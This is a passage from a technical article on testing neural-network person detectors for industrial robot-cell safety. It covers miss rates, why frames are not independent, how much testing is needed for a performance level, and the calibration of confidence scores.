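| True object | Detector | Reported as person | Reported as vehicle | Reported as robot | Not reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | A | 970 | 12 | 8 | 10 |
| Person | B | 998 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Vehicle | A | 20 | 3,970 | 5 | 5 |
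| Vehicle | B | 200 | 3,795 | 0 | 5 |
| Robot | A | 5 | 5 | 4,985 | 5 |
| Robot | B | 50 | 5 | 4,940 | 5 |

Overall accuracy can favour the less safe detector. Detector A is right 99.3% of the time and detector B 97.3%, but A misses 30 people and B misses only two. B also causes 250 needless stops, ten times as many as A. Averaging the detection rates of the three classes still ranks A higher, at 98.7% to 97.8%. Even B is far from reliable enough. If every person in the test stood for one approach, B would miss someone about every 17 hours at 30 approaches an hour.

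Mean average precision (mAP), the usual score for object detectors, can hide poor detection of people. Precision is the share of reported detections that are correct. For each class, mAP averages precision over the full range of detection rates, including rates far too low for a safety function. It then averages the classes, so a gain on vehicles can offset a loss on people.

Published results often leave out sensitivity, the share of people the system detects, which is the figure that matters most for safety. *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) reports 97.9% accuracy and 99.5% precision in classifying people in the high-risk zone, and concludes that the system keeps the operator safe. If half of the test images showed a person in that zone, these figures would imply that the system missed the person in about 4% of those images. If one in ten did,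 the miss rate would be about 21%. *Human and Small Animal Detection Using Multiple Millimeter-Wave Radars and Data Fusion* rightly treats sensitivity as more important than precision in safety applications.

*Micro-Doppler Based Human-Robot Classification Using Ensemble and Deep Learning Approaches* (2017) includes a rare table with separate figures for people and robots. Its radar system misclassified about 0.6% of humans as robots. That is a good result for a classifier, but if a cell relied on one such classification per approach, 30 approaches an hour would produce a dangerous error every five or six hours on average. The system also handled only one moving target at a time, and a cell may contain several people, some of them standing still.

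### Body parts

If the robot always stops before contact, the network must detect the closest part of the body but does not need to identify it. If it cannot reliably detect hands and arms, the allowance C must be large enough to account for them.

If a cell also allows gentle contact, it matters whether the network labels body parts correctly. For sustained contact, ISO/TS 15066 permits a force of 65 N on the face, 130 N on the lower leg and 220 N on the thigh. In the experiment by Bricher and Müller, the speed limit for the thigh was four times that for the lower leg. If the network mistook a lower leg for a thigh, the robot could strike it with sixteen times the intended kinetic energy. The opposite mistake would only waste time. A cautious design therefore uses the strictest limit whenever the body part is uncertain.

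In *Toward safe separation distance monitoring from RGB-D sensors in human-robot interaction*, Švarný, Straka and Hoffmann (2018) check the distance between every marked point on the body and every marked point on the robot. An engineer can set a larger distance for some pairs, such as the head and the gripper, than for others. This works only if the network finds those points. Each body part on which a speed or distance depends therefore needs its own detection rate, because an average over the whole body would hide results as poor as those for outstretched forearms in Bricher and Müller's tests.

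### Distance

Missing a person at 8 m usually does no harm. In the example cell, where the protective separation distance is 2.21 m without C, a person walking straight at the robot from 8 m takes 3.6 s to reach the boundary. A network that processes ten images a second has about 36 more chances to detect them in that time. But if the network first detects the person at 1 m, the gap closes in 0.38 s, and the system needs 0.37 s to start braking.

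A score that weights all misses equally is a poor measure of safety. A more useful measure is the share of approaches in which the network first reports the person only after they are inside the protective separation distance, since a miss farther out matters little if a timely detection follows. The collision probability that Zhang and colleagues calculate has the same advantage, because it depends on the time left to react. Both measures still give full weight to systematic failures, because a person whom the network never recognises at 8 m may well stay undetected all the way to the robot.

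Detection can get worse as people get closer. The narrow-angle thermal camera that Himmelsbach and colleagues tested gave lower readings at 0.5 m and 1 m than farther away, because the person's head was above the field of view and long sleeves covered the arms. A camera on the robot or at table height can have the same problem, which tests at a middle distance would not reveal.

*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes systems that compute everywhere the person and the robot could move and let the robot operate about 0.2 m from the person, provided that measurements of the person's pose are continuously available. A hand moving at 2.0 m/s, the speed ISO 13855 assumes, covers that distance in 0.1 s. The fastest network Bricher and Müller tested had a worst-case latency three times as long, so a camera and network like theirs could not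 prevent contact at this range.

In a cell that restarts automatically, the network must also keep detecting a person who may stand still beside the arm for minutes. *Firefly*, a study of thermal sensing for shared workplaces, lists three requirements that no common sensor type fully meets at once: recognising a stationary person, telling people from clutter, and keeping people anonymous.

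## How are person detectors tested, and how much testing is enough?

Testing a person detector means estimating how often it will miss somebody in a particular cell. Pai calculates how low that rate must be but does not explain how to verify that a detector achieves it. To do so, engineers state the operating conditions, collect images that cover them, set some of the images aside for testing, count the misses under each condition, and check whether several misses have the same cause.

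In *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues at Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, describe this process for a robot arm in a laboratory set up like a production hall. Their detector has to stop the arm for a person but not for an automated vehicle. They took their procedure from ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles, because they found no equivalent for machinery.

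### Operating conditions and images

Kurzidem and colleagues sorted the operating conditions into three categories. "Environment" covers dust, light and temperature. "Dynamic elements" covers people, vehicles and anything people carry. "Scenery" covers the background, the layout and the places where something could hide a person or cast a shadow. Each entry has limits, which for people include the standard speeds for walking and moving arms and an acceleration of 2 m/s². The researchers add a factor to the list whenever a test shows that it affects the detector.

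Nobody can write down exactly what a person looks like, so the training images take the place of a specification. If nobody thinks of welders in face shields, they will probably be missing from both the training and test images, and the test result will look good even if the detector misses them.

The test images also have to come from the right viewpoint, because a detection rate measured at eye level gives little evidence of how a detector will perform with a ceiling camera. Ceiling cameras are useful in a robot cell because less equipment blocks their view, but many detectors perform poorly on people seen from above. *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking* (2026) reports that, in street scenes filmed from a height, an off-the-shelf network found 43% of the pedestrians in one scene and 26% in another, even with images at twice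 its default resolution. In a third scene, filmed from almost directly overhead, it found 9%, though that figure comes from only six frames. Pedestrians in a street also take up less of the image than a worker below a factory ceiling, which may make them harder to detect.

Software that selects the images can introduce gaps of its own. *Auditing Quality Filters for Long-Tail Human Data Curation* (Agarwal, Sekar and Vemula, 2026) examined this at Gritt Robotics, whose robots work among crews building solar farms. The pipeline finds people in site images, estimates the position of their joints and discards uncertain estimates. Kneeling, squatting and deeply bent workers made up only about 2% of the 3,762 examples that remained. Judged by four separate cues, such as the shape of the box around the person, the filter kept these poses only 0.26 to 0.66 times as often as others. The cues can be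 wrong, and none covers people the detector missed. Even so, the share of these poses in a filtered dataset may understate how often workers adopt them.

The test images must be separate from the training images. A random split of frames does not achieve this, because consecutive frames show the same people in nearly the same positions, so near-copies of the training images end up in the test set. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, note that ISO/PAS 8800 lists this as a lack of independence. Assigning each recording entirely to either training or testing avoids the problem. For a robot cell it makes sense to separate people and days as well, so that the network is not tested on workers and clothing that appeared in its training images.

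Even with a clean split between training and test data, a test measures the miss rate only for the kind of images somebody chose to collect. Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, point out that the usual error margins assume a random sample, whereas dataset makers choose categories and fill them with whatever images they can get. They conclude that a larger dataset does not solve the problem, because collecting more images in the same way leaves the same bias. As evidence, they cite image classifiers that did much worse on new test sets, although these were collected by the same procedure as the original ones.

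Goldman and Tsotsos allow that some domains come close to random sampling. For example, all the X-ray images that one hospital takes in a year could serve as a random sample for that hospital, provided its X-rays change little from year to year. A robot cell is more like this hospital than like a street. The camera is fixed and the same few dozen people come and go, so a recording of every approach over several weeks is a fair sample of the approaches to that cell. The recording is not a fair sample for other cells, and one made in July lacks winter jackets and low sun.

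### The Fraunhofer test

Kurzidem and colleagues mounted three cameras on the ceiling around the robot arm to record colour and depth from different angles, so a person hidden from one camera might be visible to another. They used publicly available detection algorithms and looked for scenes in which these had difficulty. When they found a new kind of difficulty, they recorded more examples of it.

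Their test set contained 2,520 frames with 7,532 labelled people, about three per frame. The detector missed 1,897 of them, or 25.2%.

This figure is not an estimate of the miss rate in a working cell, because a normal shift contains far fewer hard scenes. It is not an upper limit either, since workers may do things that nobody staged in the laboratory. The test is more useful for identifying causes. Kurzidem and colleagues grouped the dangerous situations they found into occlusion (such as a worker carrying a box that hides most of the body), unusual poses (a person bending down to tie a shoe) and unexpected appearance (someone in a fire protection suit). They attribute the trouble with poses to common training datasets, in which people mostly walk or stand upright. They do not say how many of the 1,897 misses had each cause, so the test does not show which problem to tackle first.

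### Which people detectors miss

Larger studies, mostly of road traffic, report miss rates for these causes. The rates do not carry over to a factory, but the differences between conditions show which ones a factory test should measure separately.

Occlusion matters most when it hides the legs. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians filmed in 31 European cities. At a confidence threshold of 0.25, the detectors missed 22.5% of the pedestrians on average. The miss rate was 21.1 percentage points higher when an ankle, knee or hip was hidden than when it was visible. The difference was 12.2 points for shoulders, elbows and wrists, and 4.7 points for eyes, ears and nose. Workbenches, pallets and conveyors hide the lower body from a camera looking across them, which is the least favourable of these cases.

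Ordinary differences in posture and viewing angle also affect detection. The detectors in this study missed people with their legs straight and close together 6.8 percentage points more often than people in mid-stride, and people seen from the side 6.3 points more often than people seen from behind. The differences remained among people more than 110 pixels tall, so distance does not explain them. Workers often stand with their legs straight and close together when loading a fixture near the robot.

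The miss rate depends heavily on the confidence threshold, so a test report that omits the threshold is of little use. When Khoshkdahan and colleagues raised the threshold from 0.25 to 0.75, the miss rate of YOLOv12-S, a small general-purpose network, rose from 19.8% to 62.0%, and that of Cascade R-CNN, the best pedestrian detector, rose from 5.6% to 10.8%.

Kneeling has a larger effect than standing with the legs together. Agarwal and colleagues created 200 computer-generated construction scenes and placed the same human models in them twice, once upright and once in poses taken from their site images. Their detector found 54.6% of the upright figures and about 17 percentage points fewer of the posed ones. A crouching person takes up less of the image, so the researchers tested whether size explained the gap by shrinking the standing figures to the height of the posed ones. Among 130 people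 with an unobstructed view, this narrowed the gap from 29 to 18 percentage points.

A detector can miss people in poses that were absent from its training images. *TriSAR-3D and PaintFusion* (2026), a study of search-and-rescue robots, compares detectors trained with and without images of people lying down. Those trained without such images found almost nobody who was lying down, whichever network design they used. The overall score fell only modestly for most of them, even though these misses would be dangerous in a robot cell, where a person lying down may have fallen or been struck and be unable to step away.

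High-visibility clothing may make a person harder to detect. *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) describes tests that IIHS, a US road-safety institute, ran on the automatic brakes of three car models. Each car drove at 25 mph towards a dummy crossing its path in the dark. The Honda hit the dummy in 84% of the runs and the Mazda in 88%, while the Subaru hit it once. When the dummy wore black clothing with reflective strips on its limbs, in a pattern like that on road workers' clothing, neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed down, and IIHS does not know why.

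A car's headlamps make reflective strips shine back at it more strongly than they would at an ordinary camera in a lit hall. But a depth camera that projects infrared light could have the same problem. Many factories require reflective vests, so a test plan should treat them as a separate condition and not assume that they help detection.

In the available data, body size affects detection much more than skin tone does. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, tested eight detectors on four sets of street images that they had labelled by age and gender. The miss rate was 20.14 percentage points higher for children than for adults. The gap between women and men was 1.19 points overall but larger at night, and the gap between darker and lighter skin was 0.44 points. The skin-tone result comes from 3,513 labels in a single dataset, so it is less certain than the age result.

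Part of the detection gap between children and adults may come from height, which would also affect short adults. The safety distances for machines cover short adults but not children. Small average gaps matter too, because a worker has the same height, skin and gait on every approach. If a detector has trouble with one worker, that worker is at extra risk all day. A thousand recordings of one tester are therefore weak evidence of how well the detector will work for the next person the company hires.

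### Do nine frames make up for a weak detector?

Kurzidem and colleagues aimed for PL b, which allows fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour. A detector that misses a quarter of the people in its test images is far from that, so they proposed combining consecutive frames. The system would then miss a person only if the detector failed in every one of them. They multiplied the miss rate by itself until it fell below 10⁻⁵, which takes nine frames:

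0.2518⁹ ≈ 0.000004

But 0.000004 is the chance of missing a person throughout one window of nine frames, while the limit for PL b is a rate per hour. If there are 30 demands an hour and each depends on one such window, the rate is 30 × 0.000004 = 0.00012 dangerous misses per hour. That is 12 times the limit for PL b and slightly more than PL a allows. Nine frames would be enough for PL b only in a cell with no more than two demands an hour.

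If the frames were independent, two more, making eleven, would meet PL b at 30 demands an hour, and thirteen would meet PL d. But each extra frame takes time. At ten images a second, waiting for the ninth frame adds 0.8 s to the response time, which would lengthen the protective separation distance in the example cell from 2.21 m to about 4.3 m. A faster camera shortens the wait, but its frames are closer together in time and more alike.

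The larger weakness, which Kurzidem and colleagues acknowledge, is that the calculation works only if the samples are statistically independent. They equate independence with having no systematic errors, but their own test had found several. Consecutive frames are also not independent, because tying a shoe takes several seconds, during which nine frames in a row show practically the same picture.

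A simple model shows how quickly the benefit disappears. It assumes a 25% chance that the detector misses a person in the first frame and a fixed chance that each miss is followed by another.

| Chance that another miss follows a miss | Chance of missing the person in all nine frames | Dangerous misses at 30 demands an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (independent frames) | 0.0004% | one in 11 months of continuous operation |
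| 50% | 0.1% | one in 34 hours |
| 90% | 11% | three an hour |

Which row applies depends on why the detector missed the person. *The missing link* (2021), a study of safety arguments for automated driving, gives examples of independent and recurring errors. Errors from rain or snow can count as independent because the drops are in different places in each measurement. If the paint of an oncoming car reflects the laser badly, the error recurs every time. In a robot cell, image noise causes independent errors, as rain does, and a fire protection suit causes recurring ones, as the paint does.

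Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, show how software that tracks objects from frame to frame can go wrong when it treats missed detections as independent. In one of their examples, a laser-based detector missed a car for three frames, probably because the car was black and far away. Over those frames, the tracker's estimated probability that the car exists falls from 99.9% to 11% if it treats misses as independent, but only to 87.5% if it allows for misses that persist. In a cell that restarts automatically, a tracker that assumes independence could register a worker as gone and start the robot beside them.

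For the same reason, the average detection rate is a poor summary of a test. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) reports simulations of an automated car following another vehicle, in which the length of the intervals without detection affected collisions much more than the overall detection rate did. Even a car with a low detection rate could avoid a crash if these intervals were short. A test of a robot cell should therefore record the longest run of misses during each approach and compare it with the time available before the person reaches the protective separation distance.

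Some people may stay undetected however many frames the system examines. Suppose the nine-frame calculation holds for 99% of demands, and the other 1% are of a kind that the network always misses, such as a worker hidden behind a tall crate on a trolley. The chance of a miss per demand is then

0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.000004 ≈ 0.01

At 30 demands an hour, this is 0.3 dangerous misses per hour, or about one every three hours and twenty minutes. That rate is 30,000 times the limit for PL b. Examining a hundred frames would not change it, because nearly all the misses come from the 1% of demands that the network always misses. To meet PL b at this demand rate, no more than one demand in three million could be of that kind, or about one in 11 years of continuous operation.

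### How many demands without a miss are enough?

A tester can work out how much evidence a claim needs by assuming that the detector performs perfectly in the test. Let p be the probability of a miss per demand. The chance that a detector gets through n independent demands without a single miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. If this chance is 5% or less, a detector with a miss rate of p or worse would very probably have failed the test. After a test without misses, the tester can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below p. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

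n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To confirm the 0.000004 from the nine-frame calculation, a tester would need 3/0.000004 = 750,000 independent demands without a miss.

The same rule applies to rates per hour, with hours in place of demands.

| Claim to confirm | Limit | Operation without a dangerous miss | Demands at 30 an hour |
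|---|---|---|---|
| Nine-frame result | 0.000004 per demand | 25,000 hours (2.9 years) | 750,000 |
| PL b | 10⁻⁵ per hour | 300,000 hours (34 years) | 9 million |
| PL d | 10⁻⁶ per hour | 3 million hours (340 years) | 90 million |
| PL e | 10⁻⁷ per hour | 30 million hours (3,400 years) | 900 million |

These numbers are minimums. A single miss during the test raises the requirement from 3/p to about 4.7/p, or 4.7 million hours for PL d. If the engineers retrain the network to remove the fault, they have a new detector and, strictly speaking, must restart the count.

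Staging approaches to the robot speeds up testing, but not enough. If one person walked up to it every ten seconds, day and night, 750,000 demands would take 87 days and 90 million would take 28 years. Repeated approaches by the same person along the same path are also not independent trials.

What counts as one trial can determine whether a test gives a definite answer. Patel and Jung studied detectors that find cars in laser measurements, asking whether a limit on the share of false detections that holds in one condition, such as clear weather, also holds in another, such as rain. Of their 240 comparisons, 168 gave a definite answer when they counted every frame as independent, but only 5 did when they counted whole recordings, and none of those 5 concerned the limits they had set as targets. Even their least strict target, 1%, requires about 300 independent recordings without an error,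 and the larger of their two datasets left only 67 for the test. The same arithmetic applies to missed detections.

The Fraunhofer test is much smaller when counted in scenes rather than in its 7,532 labelled people. If each staged scene lasted ten frames, the 2,520 frames would contain 252 scenes. Even if the detector had missed nobody, the test would have shown only that the miss rate was below about 1.2% per scene. That limit is still tens of thousands of times the rate that PL b allows at 30 demands an hour.

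### Ways to reduce the burden

Running a cell for 340 years before selling it is impractical. Several methods reduce the testing needed, but each replaces part of the test with an assumption that needs its own evidence.

Simulation can produce millions of approaches, including ones too dangerous to stage, but it is hard to show that a network responds to computer-generated people as it does to real ones. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, replacing one set of upright human models with another raised the detection rate by about 17 points, with positions, lighting and background unchanged. The choice of graphics thus had as much effect as kneeling. The detector had also found 87.5% of the people in a small set of real photographs, far more than in the simulated scenes. A miss rate from simulation therefore can't support a claim of one miss in millions. Comparisons within a simulation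 are more trustworthy if the human models stay the same, and testers can use them to choose which poses to re-create with real people.

The draft of IEC 62998-1 (IEC, 2026) adds a binding annex on simulation, which the 2019 edition lacked. The annex covers models for simulated tests and includes a procedure for verifying them. The draft may still change before its scheduled publication in 2027.

Light curtains and scanners are traditionally tested with test pieces, which the IEC 61496 standards design to represent parts of an adult's body by shape and reflectivity. A dummy is a much weaker test of a neural network. When IIHS tested the Mazda with the same dummy in different clothing, under the brightest street lighting, the car cut its speed by 84% when the dummy wore black, by 32% when it wore white, and not at all when it wore reflective strips. Each result therefore applies only to the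 clothing tested. A dummy is still useful for measuring response time, which requires many identical approaches, and for checking at the start of a shift that the camera works.

Testing only the worst case saves a great deal of work, but engineers have to know what the worst case is. They know it for a light curtain because the physics is simple, but their intuition about a neural network can be wrong. The Subaru avoided the dummy with reflective strips both without street lighting and under the brightest lighting, and hit it only at the lighting level in between. This was a single run and may have been chance, but a plan that tested only the two extremes would have recorded no collision.

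Deliberately choosing hard cases, as the Fraunhofer researchers did, is still useful for finding systematic failures. Random testing needs about a million demands to encounter a situation that arises once in a million, whereas a tester who thinks of that situation can try it in a minute. Such a search can show that a detector is unsafe, but finding no failures does not establish a miss rate, because the result depends on which cases the testers think of.

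Testing in working cells avoids the question of whether the test conditions are realistic. In shadow mode, the network runs while a conventional scanner protects the workers, so its errors harm nobody. Whenever the scanner registers an entry and the network reports no person, someone can check the recording for a miss. At 30 demands an hour, a cell that runs two shifts, or about 4,000 hours a year, provides 120,000 demands a year. A single cell would need about six years to reach 750,000 demands, and 100 cells would need seven and a half years to reach 90 million. Nobody could change the network during that time, and the cells would have to be similar enough for their results to be combined.

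Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose a way to avoid missing the detector's weak spots when using such data. They divide the operating conditions into situations, for example by weather and lighting, estimate the detector's reliability in each one, and weight the estimates by how often each situation occurs. Each estimate starts from a cautious prior assumption that has less influence as evidence accumulates. With a neutral prior worth two observations, the expected miss rate after n demands without a miss is 1/(n + 2).

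Suppose a cell has recorded 10,000 walking approaches and 20 crouching ones, all detected, and that 1% of future approaches will be crouching. Pooling the data gives an expected miss rate of 0.01%. Estimating the two separately gives 0.01% for walking and 4.5% for crouching, for a weighted average of 0.055%, more than five times the pooled figure. The separate estimates also show where more data would help most. Herd and colleagues tested their method on a network that detects pedestrians from a car and report that it revealed local weaknesses and gaps in the data that a single global rate had hidden. The method assumes that the miss rate is roughly constant within each situation. If reflective vests cause misses but are not one of the factors that define the situations, the method will not reveal the problem.

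Field data may also count for less in certification than their realism suggests, because the scope of IEC's draft excludes "proven in use" arguments. In these, a manufacturer relies on a long record of trouble-free operation.

Testers can include evidence from earlier tests or similar cells in the same calculation. If that evidence is equivalent to m demands without a miss, they need only 3/p − m more. It counts in full only if the camera, the network and the people were comparable. Halving the requirement for PL d would take earlier evidence equivalent to 1.5 million hours, so using such evidence to shorten a test is more realistic for PL b.

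The other option is to permit the network a higher miss rate. The number of test demands needed is inversely proportional to that rate, so if separate equipment reliably caught 99% of the people the network misses, the network would need only a hundredth of the testing. Kurzidem and colleagues added conventional motion detection for this purpose, although it would not detect a worker who stands still.

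## What does a detector's confidence score mean?

A test gives one miss rate across everyone in it, whereas a confidence score applies to a single detection. The score might therefore help tell doubtful detections from reliable ones while the robot is running. But a score of 0.9 does not by itself mean a 90% chance that a person is there, and a person the network misses may have no score at all.

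### Where the score comes from

For each candidate box, the network's last layer produces a number z for each object class. This number can be positive or negative and of any size. A fixed function, usually the sigmoid, squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function converts a detector's raw class output, z, into a score between 0 and 1. A z of 0 gives a score of 0.50, a z of 2 gives 0.88, and a z of 4 gives 0.98. *Ev-YOLO* (Barbarit--Gaboriau, Laghmara and colleagues, 2026) describes this step for YOLOv8, a widely used detector that scores each class separately.

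The sigmoid maps any number z to a value between 0 and 1, so its output always looks like a probability. The score gets its meaning from training, which raises z where the training images show a labelled person and lowers it elsewhere. According to *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (Riedlinger, Maag and Gottschalk, 2025), the usual training objective mainly rewards picking the right class, so the scores tend towards the extremes and are often too high.

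Even an accurate score gives the probability that a detection counts as correct, which is a narrower claim than "a person is there". Evaluators usually count a detection as correct if its class is right and the area its box shares with the labelled box is more than half the total area the two boxes cover. If the labelled box covers a worker from head to foot, a box around the upper 45% of the body counts as wrong even though a person is there, and a box around the upper 55% counts as correct without including the legs.

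The score does not measure danger either. *Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis* (2026) examined 973 detections made by robots and reports that the lowest score in each control cycle explained 9.1% of the variation in risk, while the distance to the nearest obstacle explained 36.8%.

Detectors usually produce several overlapping boxes for the same person. Non-maximum suppression removes the duplicates by keeping the box with the highest score, deleting every box that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeating this with the remaining boxes. If one worker stands behind another as seen from the camera, it may delete one worker's only box, and the box it keeps may belong to the worker farther from the robot.

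Duplicate removal can also change what the scores mean. In tests of Faster R-CNN, an older detector, *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022) found that post-processing changed the scores from too low to too high. One likely reason is that the highest of several noisy scores tends to be an overestimate. Engineers should therefore check the scores at the end of the software chain. Jocher, Qiu and colleagues write in *Ultralytics YOLO26* (2026) that most detectors based on convolutional networks still need duplicate removal. They trained YOLO26 to return one box per object directly.

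### Calibration and how to measure it

The usual measure of calibration, the match between scores and observed frequencies, is the expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts the detections into bins by score, compares the average score in each bin with the share of correct detections, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of detections:

ECE = Σ (detections in bin / all detections) × |share correct − average score|

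The table works through ten invented detections.

| Score range | Scores | Average score | Correct | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.95, 0.90, 0.90, 0.85 | 0.90 | 3 of 4 | 0.15 | 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.06 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.75, 0.70, 0.65 | 0.70 | 2 of 3 | 0.03 | 0.3 × 0.03 = 0.01 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.35, 0.30, 0.25 | 0.30 | 2 of 3 | 0.37 | 0.3 × 0.37 = 0.11 |

The ECE is 0.18, but it does not show that the high scores are too high and the low scores too low. Two of the three detections with scores below 0.4 were real people. If the engineer sets the confidence threshold at 0.5, the software discards all three. This lowers the ECE to 0.10 for the remaining seven detections, but the detector then misses two more people.

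If the images had contained five more people and the network had missed them all, the ECE would still be 0.18, because a missed person has no score to check. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026) summarises Kuzucu and colleagues' objection that the usual measures neglect missed objects and depend on the threshold.

A detector can find fewer people without its calibration getting worse, so calibration alone doesn't show how well it detects people. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on street images taken in clear daylight and tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness. YOLO11m found 55% of people in clear daylight but only 36% at night, while its ECE improved slightly, from 0.021 to 0.014.

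Boxes that nobody would use can also lower a detector's ECE. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) points out that detectors produce many detections with scores near zero. Suppose a detector returns 900 boxes scored 0.01, all wrong, and 100 boxes scored 0.90, of which 70 are right. Its ECE is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.029, which looks good even though the 0.90 scores are 20 percentage points too high.

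Engineers can correct scores after training. Temperature scaling divides every logit z by the same number. Dividing by 2, for example, turns a score of 0.98 into 0.88. Guo and colleagues introduced the method in 2017 after finding that deep networks were systematically overconfident. Isotonic regression replaces each score with the share of correct detections among those with similar scores, without reversing the order of the scores. *Correctness Metric Matters*, by Kuzucu and colleagues, reports that isotonic regression gave better calibration than Cal-DETR, a detector trained specifically to be well calibrated. Neither method can recover a person for whom the network produced no box.

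### Can a detector say that a space is empty?

A robot cell must determine whether the area around the robot is free of people. Riedlinger and colleagues point out that conventional detectors do not give a probability for this. The detectors return boxes, and the software treats everything outside the boxes as empty.

Riedlinger and colleagues built a network that estimates the density of objects at every point of the image. Adding up the density over a region gives the expected number of object centres in it, and the probability that the region contains none is e to the power of minus that number. If the expected number is 0.05, the probability that the region is empty is about 95%.

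On street images, the ECE of these probabilities was between 0.0006 and 0.016, depending on the network and the size of the region. The conventional detectors Faster R-CNN and CenterNet reached 0.99, close to the worst possible value. They were not designed for this question, and much of the result is probably due to how their scores were combined. The method treats the scores of neighbouring image patches as independent, so if a thousand patches are each 99% likely to be empty, it gives a probability of only 0.004% that they are all empty.

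The better figures are for object centres, but a region without an object centre can still contain an outstretched arm. Riedlinger and colleagues therefore also estimated the probability that no part of any box reaches into the region. On images from a small robot in offices, laboratories and gardens, the ECE of this estimate was between 0.09 and 0.18, compared with 0.04 or less for centres. On street images, their network also detected objects less accurately than the conventional detectors. The network estimates the probability that separation monitoring needs, but not yet well enough to support a performance level.

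### Scores near and far from the camera

A detector can be well calibrated on average but badly calibrated close to the robot. Suppose it gives 200 detections a score of 0.8, 100 of them near the robot and 100 farther away. If 60 of the near detections and all of the far ones are correct, then 80% are correct overall and the expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. But the scores near the robot are 20 percentage points too high.

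Calibration measures for detectors therefore also sort detections by the position and size of the box. With a fixed camera, both are related to distance, because a person usually looks smaller when farther away. In *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection*, Küppers, Kronenberger and colleagues (2020) used five bins each for score, horizontal position, vertical position, width and height. That makes 5⁵ = 3,125 combinations, so 20 detections in each would require 62,500 in total. For a single robot cell, an engineer would have to use fewer bins, such as three distance zones.

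Calibration varies with object size. *Beyond Classification* (2023) compared the detectors RetinaNet and FCOS and found similar calibration errors for small objects. For medium-sized objects, FCOS had smaller calibration errors, even though both detectors had the same accuracy score.

### After a change of lighting, clothing or camera

Calibration records how often detections with a given score were correct in the calibration data, but that frequency can change when conditions in the cell change. In summer, 80% of the detections scored 0.8 may be correct. In winter, workers hang padded jackets beside the cell, the network scores the jackets 0.8 too, and the share of correct detections at that score falls. Workers wearing the jackets may also get lower scores, so that many detections scored 0.3 are real people. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey, describes both kinds of error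 and notes that recalibrating a detector is difficult without labelled images from the new conditions.

Barbarit--Gaboriau and colleagues measured how large the effect can be. They trained YOLOv8n, the smallest version of YOLOv8, on one set of street images and tested it on two others, counting only cars and pedestrians. Its accuracy score (mAP) fell from 91 to 6 on a dataset with bad weather and to 18 on the other. The network found few of the cars and pedestrians but was still confident in its detections. Because its scores were much too high, its ECE rose from 0.034 to 0.154 on the bad-weather dataset and to 0.188 on the other.

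In the tests by Mahin and colleagues, the same network design had an ECE below 0.02 in all conditions. The two groups trained it on different images and may have handled low-scoring boxes differently. DETR, a detector of another design, had an ECE of 0.44 in clear weather and 0.58 at night. At most about a third of its night-time detections in any class were correct, so most of the error must have come from scores that were too high. An engineer therefore cannot infer the calibration of one trained detector from that of another, even if both have the same name.

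Changing the sensor input can have a similar effect. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Paired Thermal Channel Is Two Orthogonal Axes*, added the measured temperature difference between a person and the surroundings to the input of an infrared person detector. The ECE was 0.142 with the real measurements, but only about 0.05 when they scrambled the measurements or removed their absolute scale. Temperature scaling removed only part of the error. The real measurements also gave better detection than values derived from the grey image, so an upgrade that finds more people can make the scores less reliable.

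When a type of object is missing from the training data, a detector either labels it as a class from that data, with a score above the threshold, or does not detect it (*FindMeIfYouCan*, 2025). In a robot cell, the detector could label a worker in an unfamiliar protective suit as a machine, with a high score.

Recalibration can make a detector's confidence scores more reliable without improving its detection. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that, on foggy street images, isotonic regression improved calibration, but fog still made the detector less accurate. It concludes that thresholds tuned on familiar data do not guarantee any particular miss rate after conditions change.

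### Other estimates of uncertainty

An ensemble consists of several networks that do the same job, and their disagreement indicates uncertainty. *Leveraging Multi-Rater Annotations to Calibrate Object Detectors in Microscopy Imaging* (2026) counts a missing box as a score of 0. If three of five networks give a person 0.9 and two report nothing, the average is 0.54. The ensemble can therefore still detect a person whom one network misses, but not a person whom all five miss, and networks trained on the same images may well miss the same people. Running the networks one after another also multiplies the processing time, which lengthens the protective separation distance.

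A single network can also estimate its own uncertainty. Barbarit--Gaboriau and colleagues modified YOLOv8 to output evidence for and against each class, and did something similar for the edges of the boxes. Little evidence of either kind means high uncertainty. Wrong detections had higher edge uncertainty than correct ones in 93% to 98% of comparisons, compared with 79% to 88% for the unmodified network. The modified network's ECE on the bad-weather images was only 0.0012, although its accuracy score there was 6.7. The researchers caution that part of the low ECE comes from scores that are slightly too low.

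A second model can also be used to check each detection. *SAM3-O2D2* (Görnhardt, Bartels and Fingscheidt, 2026) prompts SAM3, a general image model, to find an object of the class that the detector reported. If SAM3 finds no such object at that place, the method treats the object as unfamiliar. This can expose a wrong label, but it does not search for people the detector missed.

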